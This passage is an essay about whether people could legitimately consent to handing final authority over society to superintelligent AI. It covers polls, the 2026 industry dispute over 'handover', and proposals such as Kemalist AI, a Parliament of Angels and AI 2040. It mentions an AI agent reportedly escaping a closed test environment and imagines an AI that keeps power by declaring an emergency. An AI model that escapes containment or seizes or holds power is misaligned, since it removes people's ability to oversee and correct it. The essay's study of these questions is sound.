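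Other American polls have found similar views on the pace of AI development. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. In that survey, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The same year, about six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that they wanted more control over AI's role in their own lives. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 in which 57% opposed building a data centre in their community. However, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, so this poll is weak evidence of people's views on who should govern.

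### What people say elsewhere

Americans make up less than 5% of the world's adults, and they are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025, Pew surveyed people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

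British opinion looks more like American opinion. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those adults, 60% would ban the development of AI smarter than humans, and only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest. Since campaigners paid for both this survey and the Future of Life Institute's, their exact percentages deserve some caution.

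Advocates of handover can find more support in an older survey. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national legislators and giving the seats to an AI. Support was 51% among Europeans (66% among Spaniards) and 75% among Chinese respondents, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans opposed the idea. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the proposal was closer to delegation than handover, because a parliament that gives some of its seats to an AI can take them back. Still, many people evidently trust their politicians so little that an AI sounds better. Because opinion varied so much between countries, a worldwide vote on handover could go quite differently from an American one.

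### What a poll can show about consent

A poll records preferences, so it cannot authorise a handover. Respondents may also have thought about the question for only ten seconds. At the Manchester deliberative poll on crime, a weekend of reading and discussion moved opinion on prison by 19 points. A shift that large could lower the share who reject superintelligent rule from 59% to 40%, though discussion could just as easily raise it.

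Polls are much better evidence that people have *not* consented than that they have. Anyone who treats silence or everyday use of AI as consent is presuming what people think. On Davis's reading of Locke, we may presume consent only until there is evidence against it, and a survey in which 68% want humans to make all major decisions is such evidence. An advocate of the handover could still appeal to hypothetical consent and say that people would agree if they understood more. The polls do not refute that, but they make it harder to claim that people actually agree.

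A favourable poll would not be enough to show that living people consent to a handover. If 70% of people approved of AI rule in 2030, that would be a good reason to hold a vote, but the other 30% would still have whatever rights they have now.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it.

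Most warnings about AI concern safety alone, but the Statement would keep the ban in place until the public accepted superintelligence, even if every expert agreed it was safe. This comes close to requiring consent, but the Statement does not specify whose buy-in is needed or how to measure it. Buy-in could mean a series of favorable polls, an act of Congress, or a worldwide referendum, which would produce very different results.

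Even if people supported building a superintelligence, they would still need to consent separately to a handover. They might be happy for companies to build a superintelligent system that cured diseases and took orders, but horrified to learn that it would have the final say.

The Statement has not produced a ban. Companies have kept working towards superintelligence, and American legislation on AI has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Stanton adds that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, since midterm voters showed they were unhappy about AI. The Statement's ideas have had more influence on what companies say. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring proof of adequate safeguards before AI progresses past certain levels of capability, which resembles the Statement's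 safety condition.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Until recently, people in the AI industry discussed handover mostly among themselves. Dean Ball helped change that in October with a Harvard lecture against the "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably take over. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson. On 18 November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), with an author's note in which Ball says the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

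A week later, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The article, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Litigation had also revealed an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that Dario Amodei has often argued in public for human control.

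Executives at rival companies were already distancing themselves from the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk has been more fatalistic, repeating his long-held view that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", although he supports technology that would let human brains keep up with it.

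Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. He wrote that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI needs to be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said that even if one central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, says Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has a more mixed view of letting it do particular jobs from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

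Amodei's distinction is essentially between handover and delegation, and most of his earlier remarks quoted by Axios describe delegation. He had said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. Both are delegation because a hospital or university could take the authority back. He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which is close to the opposite of the argument for handover. His 2024 suggestion that AIs might distribute an economy's resources fits least well, though he offered it as one possible future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

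People who follow the company closely disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the 2023 slide had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate, based on impression rather than a survey, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a larger share inside the companies.

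Axios and Amodei could both be right, since a chief executive can reject a view that many of his employees hold. His own opinion also matters less than it seems, because if the company's systems end up with final authority, people will have lost self-rule whether or not he wanted them to.

### What the companies now promise

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a short statement of the company's position. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their pledge that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI would track progress with perplexity,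 a measure of how well a model predicts text.

As Constantin points out, the statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. It leaves society to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence, without saying how. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh for a first proposal, and OpenAI reasonably argues that limits have to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But the proposed limits cannot stop any company until someone sets a number.

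Amodei published his own essay a few hours earlier, calling for a speed limit on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build better ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, less time than most countries need to organise a referendum.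 Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, so it is fairer to judge the company by whether longer waits follow.

Both companies now say they oppose a handover, but Mowshowitz doubts that either has a way to avoid one. He thinks most AI leaders know that the public does not want it, have nothing better to offer, and talk about democracy in the hope that someone will work out the details later. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has at least described what success would require. Trustworthy AIs would have to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones, and people would have to be able to monitor them all. Mowshowitz notes that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

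Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. The accusation is fair, but it applies to every company that builds systems it may not be able to overrule. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus too. A sincere disavowal shows what a company hopes for, but the public also needs to know what the company will do if those hopes fail.

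### When companies decide and the public objects

The journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that any legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. Companies have instead asked people how they would like to adjust it. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Claude. Lovely objects that Anthropic alone decided what to do with their suggestions. Whoever chooses the question has much of the power over the answer, as would whoever set the order of votes on a handover, and people who can only suggest changes to the AI cannot refuse it.

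Timing makes this worse. In February 2026 Amodei said that representative governments might eventually have input into Claude's principles, but not now, because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which "would be the work of years". Yet Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that another year or two of current trends would probably produce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. If he is right about both, the technology will arrive before the process that is supposed to govern it. That is a strong reason to slow the technology down. Amodei does call for a slower pace, but so far he has offered a delay of only weeks.

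Companies can reply that they are breaking no law, and that elected legislators could ban superintelligence but have not. This reply has some merit, because elected governments have more right than pollsters to speak for the public, and a company that followed surveys would not be very democratic either.

But a legislature does not authorise everything that might follow from an activity just by not forbidding it. No law gives a company the power to transfer a country's government to someone else, just as a car maker's freedom to build fast cars does not include permission to drive them dangerously. The reply also assumes that legislators are free to act. If a company tells them that its rivals or foreign governments will go ahead regardless, they may hold back only because they believe the claim.

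If companies went ahead anyway, the AI's authority would depend on which view of consent is right. If only the quality of decisions matters, it would depend on how well the AI governed. On the other three views, the AI would have no more authority than the men who overthrew the Hawaiian queen. People might still obey it out of fear or because its rules were sensible, but they would have no duty to leave it in power and would be right to take control back if they could.

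The public has some practical influence. As Teslo points out, San Francisco depends on millions of people elsewhere who run the banks and power plants, keep the water clean, and serve on juries. Voters can also replace politicians who ignore them. This influence will shrink if AI takes over those jobs, so people who object have good reason to act early.

### Whether inevitability removes the need to ask

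The developer who told Teslo that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point" would say that asking people for consent is pointless if a handover is coming whatever they say.

That belief combines several predictions: that someone will build a superintelligence, that it will come soon, and that it will end up with final authority. People can accept some of these and reject others. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable", but describes the belief that it must end in doom as both false and self-fulfilling. The same could be true of the belief that a handover must happen. Ball's point about the lack of mass unemployment so far counts mainly against the prediction about authority.

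When AI developers say that nobody can stop, they are partly predicting their own behaviour, and that prediction does not excuse them for continuing. They have a better excuse, which is that a company that stopped alone might only let a rival win. Yet OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and Anthropic has now delayed a model by six weeks. These pauses show that companies can stop for a while, but not that one could stop for years while the others carried on.

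If competition is the real obstacle, asking the public becomes more important. Teslo says some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. That force would most likely be a group of governments acting together, and governments are more likely to impose an expensive ban if they know their voters want one.

Whether a handover comes soon also matters a great deal to people now alive, and refusing one now can be well worthwhile even if it is inevitable. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog is right to expect AI to take over eventually, but people could delay it for 100 years by refusing. Nearly everyone alive today could then live out their lives under human government, and their descendants would decide with a century more of evidence.

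Even if a handover were certain to happen soon, people's consent would still matter. A woman with a terminal illness will die whatever she decides, but her doctors still need her permission to operate, and she may prefer to go home. People facing a handover could likewise have views about which AI would govern, what rights it would have to respect, and whether dissenters could keep some territory.

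Their answers would deserve respect, but they would resemble the choice of the Cherokee who signed the Treaty of New Echota because they thought the land was lost anyway. Agreeing to the best terms available is different from agreeing that the land should change hands. A company that really believed a handover was unavoidable could honestly say it had consulted people about the terms, but not that they had chosen the handover.

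## How proposed handovers measure up to the conditions

A company that wanted people to choose a handover, not just comment on its terms, would have to give them a definite proposal. To judge it, people would need to know who gets a say, what information those people would have, whether they could refuse, and whether they could reverse the decision later. Advocates have written much more about which AI should rule than about any of these questions.

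### Alexander's five versions

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places Scott Alexander's five versions of handover on a scale that starts with human rule today and runs through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman to God. Parekh reports that Alexander has in mind a world where humans still put their own interests first, but may serve those interests best by giving aligned AIs control. The names recall forms of government that humans have tried or at least imagined. Comparing each version with the form it recalls is a rough way to test it, although Alexander's versions may differ from these forms in detail.

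An AI guardian would leave everyday politics to humans and step in when it thought they had broken the basic rules. It might never act, but it would still have the final say, because it would decide when to act. The Turkish army played a similar role after the death of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic. It saw itself as the guardian of his principles, overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time gave power back to elected civilians within a little over three years. Coup leaders don't ask for the public's consent beforehand, and a vote held afterwards is unreliable evidence of it. In 1982 about 91% of Turkish voters approved the generals' new constitution, but the generals had restricted campaigning against it, and the same vote made the leader of the coup president for seven years.

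A President Claude would meet the conditions much better. Forethought's interview with Bentham's Bulldog uses the name for elected AI representatives, one of several ways a handoff might happen. Voters could judge such a president on its record and elect someone else. If human officials ran the election and removed a president who lost, this would be delegation, as it is with human presidents. But voters would need a rule about updates, because Anthropic could otherwise change the president's character during its term. They would also have to worry that an incumbent could talk privately to every voter every day until the election.

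A Parliament of Angels proposes that several good AIs govern together and check one another. Several AIs are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are untrustworthy is 0.1%. But if half of each AI's risk comes from a flaw in their shared training methods, the chance is about 5%.

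It is also unclear whom the angels would represent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if there are no moral facts to discover, an AI should decide as if it were a parliament of the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. In an invented example, the view that only total welfare matters gets half the weight. "Person-affecting" views, on which there is generally no moral reason to create extra happy people, get 30%, and the view that an extra life is good only if it is happy enough gets 20%. This would divide influence fairly among theories, but no living person would have voted for any of the parliament's members.

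A Night Watchman is probably the lasting handover with the best chance of wide agreement, because people would give up the least under it and most already accept that the state should have more force than they do. Its rules might also be short enough for every voter to read. But a rule against violence could forbid switching the watchman off by force, so voters would need to decide in advance whether a recall counted as an attack.

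The "God" version, which Alexander seems to favour, has one advantage over a gradual slide into AI rule, which is that there is an obvious last moment for a vote, just before anyone tells the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. But voters would be approving whatever the AI later decided, so nobody could tell them what they were agreeing to, and they could not reverse the handover afterwards.

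### AI 2040

Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe a verified deal between the two countries and a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely, and keeping everything reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, as saying that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

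For consent, the plan's greatest merit is the extra decade, which would give people much longer to watch AIs at work before deciding anything permanent. People would also be in a better position to refuse. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, partly through a payment called the Citizen's Dividend. With that much growth, nobody would need to accept a handover to escape poverty. But the dividend would have to continue whichever way people voted, because otherwise they would be penalized for refusing.

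But governments make the main decisions in the plan, and the two that lead it represent only about a fifth of the world's people. American presidential candidates in the scenario try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, so American voters get some influence. Chinese citizens have no such election, and Kenyans and Brazilians would depend on what their governments could negotiate. Agreeing to slow down is also different from agreeing to what comes afterwards. The reversibility Rodriguez and Cox mention applies to the decade before superintelligence, so a handover in 2040 would need its own vote.

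### Six tests of readiness

Bentham's Bulldog would give AIs most critical decisions only after they had passed six tests:

- **Alignment:** There is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either because they behave well when they could misbehave or because researchers can inspect their motives.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** The AIs want to find moral truths and will change their minds. Professional philosophers could say whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
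- **No lock-in:** They are willing to go on revising their values.
- **Coherence:** Their preferences stay fairly stable unless they have good reasons to change them.
- **Intelligence:** They are clever enough for the decisions in question, and far ahead of humans before they take over most decisions.
- **A record on smaller decisions:** They have done well at something like running a company. A period follows in which humans still make high-stakes decisions, mostly in consultation with AI.

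All six tests measure the AI, and none measures whether people agree to its rule. Someone who passes the bar exam is fit to practise law, but nobody becomes her client until they hire her. The philosophers in the second test would judge the AI's skill, not give permission on anyone's behalf.

A seventh test, of public agreement, might conflict with the other six. Bentham's Bulldog expects the AIs' most radical moral advice to be especially unpopular, so an AI could fail the seventh test because it did so well on the second. If only the quality of decisions matters, that is a good reason for an advocate to leave public agreement out, but on any other view it is the most important test.

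The six tests would still help people who want consent, since voters would need much of the same evidence. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that even a gradual handoff would involve some definite decisions, because at some point humans would have to give AIs control of the legal system. That would be a natural time to hold a vote, though it might be too late.

On permanence, Bentham's Bulldog argues that leaving power with humans is risky too, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that human rule that may later pass to AI is not obviously safer than AI rule that may later pass back to humans. This is a fair point about risk but a weaker one about consent, because humans in charge can decide to authorise an AI, whereas a return to human rule may require the AI to agree to hand power back.

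| Proposal | Who gets a say | What they would know | Could they refuse? | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Nobody, before it steps in | Its principles, but not how it will apply them | No, if it is stronger than the government | Only if it steps aside |
| President Claude | Voters in one country | Its record in office | Yes, as a majority | Yes, while humans enforce elections |
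| Parliament of Angels | Whoever chooses the AIs | The AIs' records and debates | Only if the public chooses the members | Only if humans can dissolve it |
| Night Watchman | Whoever writes its rules | A short list of rules | Only before it starts | Only if humans can change its rules |
| God | Whoever tests it | Very little about what it will do | Only before it starts | No |
| *AI 2040* | Governments, led by two | Ten more years of evidence | Partly, where leaders face elections | During the delay, but perhaps not after it |
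| Six readiness tests | Nobody | The test results, if someone publishes them | No | Ideally, if the handover is early |

President Claude does best, but it is a handover only if the elections stop working.

### The most demanding process that people could carry out

A much more demanding process is possible. It might take 20 years:

- **Year 0:** Every country votes on whether to begin. Countries that vote no stay outside.
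- **Years 0 to 15:** AI takes on limited powers in three stages of five years, such as hospitals and transport, then courts and budgets, then defence. Each power expires unless voters renew it, and humans practise taking it back.
- **Year 15:** Voters decide whether to make the whole arrangement permanent. This needs two thirds of the votes worldwide and a majority in each country that takes part.
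- **Years 15 to 20:** Dissenters set up enclaves and find out whether their neighbours respect them.
- **Year 20:** The same question needs the same majorities again.

As long as humans can dismiss the AI, this process produces only delegation. The last two votes therefore decide whether to give up the power to dismiss it. People who want AI to run nearly everything, but still want to be able to dismiss it, could vote no at that point and keep the existing arrangement.

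The length of the process also helps because every child alive at the start would be old enough to vote at the end, although by then about as many new children would be too young.

Holding the votes would be difficult but possible. About 642 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, which took six weeks. A worldwide vote with 60% turnout would be more than five times as large, but nearly 200 countries would share the work.

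If 60% of the world's 5.8 billion adults take part in the last vote and two thirds of those voters say yes, about 2.3 billion people will have agreed to the handover, or 40% of adults and 28% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Another 1.2 billion will have voted no, 2.3 billion adults will not have voted, and 2.4 billion people will have been too young to vote. Even if every voter said yes, only 42% of humanity would have agreed.

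Voting twice does not prove that the same people consented both times. Only 40% of adults say yes in each vote, so in theory the two groups could have no members in common. Most of them would probably be the same people, but officials could prove it only by recording how each person voted, which would end the secret ballot.

On present evidence, the process might well stop at year 0. Lovely says that nobody voted for machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance. American polls suggest he is right, at least about the United States. The likelihood of refusal doesn't justify skipping the vote, because people can consent only through a process that lets them refuse.

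### How the four views would judge the result

For someone who cares only about the quality of decisions, the 2.3 billion yes votes give the AI no authority. The votes might still make the handover more peaceful, and 15 years of limited powers would provide excellent evidence about the AI. But if it had passed every test by year 5, the remaining 15 years would look like a harmful delay. This person would also see a no vote against a wise AI as a mistake that didn't deserve respect.

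People who think a fair vote is enough would be the most likely to accept the result. The low figure of 28% need not worry them much, because an election's fairness depends on everyone having an equal chance to vote, and some people stay home in every election. They would care more about whether the choice was free and the information honest. Some would still object that humanity has never agreed to be bound by a worldwide majority. Others would say that a vote's authority depends on the losers being able to try again, and that this vote would end that chance.

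If every person must agree, the process fails because about 1.2 billion people voted no. Secure enclaves could in principle solve this for dissenters who really had everything they were entitled to. The enclaves would need room for about 1.6 billion people if those who voted no took a proportional share of the world's children with them. Even then, the 2.3 billion adults who had not voted would not have waived anything. Under a strict unanimity rule with no opt-out, Zhou's public refusal would already be enough to block the handover.

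Those who think self-rule is inalienable could welcome the first 15 years, since people could take back every power they had lent. They would reject the last two votes whatever the result, and would see the difference between 28% and 100% only as a difference in how many people had made the mistake.

Under three of the four views, then, the hardest question is the one in the final vote. A long and extensive delegation might need much less agreement, especially if it respected each person's basic rights.

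### Countries without free votes

About a fifth of the world's adults live in China, where the Communist Party allows no contested national elections. This would distort a worldwide vote on a handover. Suppose China's 1.1 billion adults had to vote, and the government reported 99% turnout and 99% in favour. If turnout elsewhere were 60%, the handover would need only about 54% of the votes in the rest of the world to reach two thirds of the worldwide total. If the government instead ordered people to vote no and reported 99% against, the handover would need about 92% of the votes in the rest of the world.

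Officials could count results only from countries where independent observers had found the vote free. The other countries could stay outside the handover, which would have no authority over them. This is the best rule available, but it could fail people who live under dictators. Someone in that position has little self-rule to lose and might prefer a benevolent AI to the dictator. Leaving out her country would treat her as having refused the handover when she had not. She could at least be given the right to move to a country that had joined, though she could use it only if her government let her leave.

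### Rivals who will not wait

Competition is probably the greatest obstacle. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises what Scott Alexander calls "plan C", a strategy Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, the more careful AI companies would build powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before reckless rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as an open bid for dominance. It would also make a vote almost impossible to organise, because the release date would depend on a rival's progress and the company might learn it only a few weeks beforehand.

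A verified agreement could remove much of this pressure. *Introducing Plan A* explains how the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites American auditors could inspect, with China making similar checks on American chips. But *AI 2040* delays superintelligence by ten years, and the process here would take twenty. Either the delay would have to be longer or the votes closer together. Halving every interval would fit the process into ten years, but many of today's children would then still be too young for the last vote.

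Even with a treaty, companies might hand over their own decisions to AI first. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who says it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were. Mowshowitz also notes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of their work they have automated. Such reports would be an easy first step, since voters cannot decide on a handover that has already happened without their knowledge.

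### Emergencies

Some dangers might leave no time for a vote. If a hostile AI were spreading through the world's computers, people might need a friendly one to respond within minutes. But people can vote on emergency powers before an emergency. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. A similar rule for AI could require more support for each extension and let the powers lapse without it. Humans would have to decide when an emergency had begun, because an AI that could declare one would have a way to keep power.

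The rule would not cover an emergency that only a permanent handover could end. Such a case is hard to rule out, and developers who faced one might be right to act without asking. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker, caught in a blizzard, who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does the right thing, but he should pay for the damage, and the cabin does not become his. An AI could likewise be justified in taking power to save humanity, yet have no right to keep it once the danger had passed.

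### Whether existing governments do any better

Advocates of handover can reply that no existing government meets these standards. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won a large parliamentary majority with 9.7 million votes, from about 14% of the population. Donald Trump won the American presidency the same year with the votes of about 23% of the population. Both figures are lower than the 28% in the worldwide example. Support for founding a government could be much lower. The historian Charles Beard estimated that no more than 100,000 men, in a country of nearly four million people, supported the United States Constitution when the states ratified it. Women and enslaved people had almost no say. Bentham's Bulldog adds that most voters know relatively little about what they are voting on.

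This reply is strong against anyone who accepts ordinary governments but rejects a handover only because too few people would have voted for it. It also counts against demanding that voters understand AI perfectly, since nobody demands that they understand tax policy that well.

The comparison with governments is much weaker when a handover is permanent. British voters gave Labour power for at most five years. The American founders left a way to amend their constitution, and later generations used it to abolish slavery and give women the vote. People today accept the Constitution partly because it has changed since 100,000 men approved it. Weak consent at the start matters less when people can keep correcting the result. A permanent handover would remove that ability, so it would need much stronger consent at the start than any government has had.

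Almost every adult alive today can still be asked about AI, unlike the Americans who had no vote in 1788. The failure of earlier governments to ask does little to justify not asking people now.

The comparison favours a handover most in a dictatorship. An AI that replaced the Kim family in North Korea without a vote would have no less consent than the Kims do, and it would probably govern far better. North Koreans might be right to celebrate, but they would have even more reason to do so if the AI organised a free election and gave up power when it lost.
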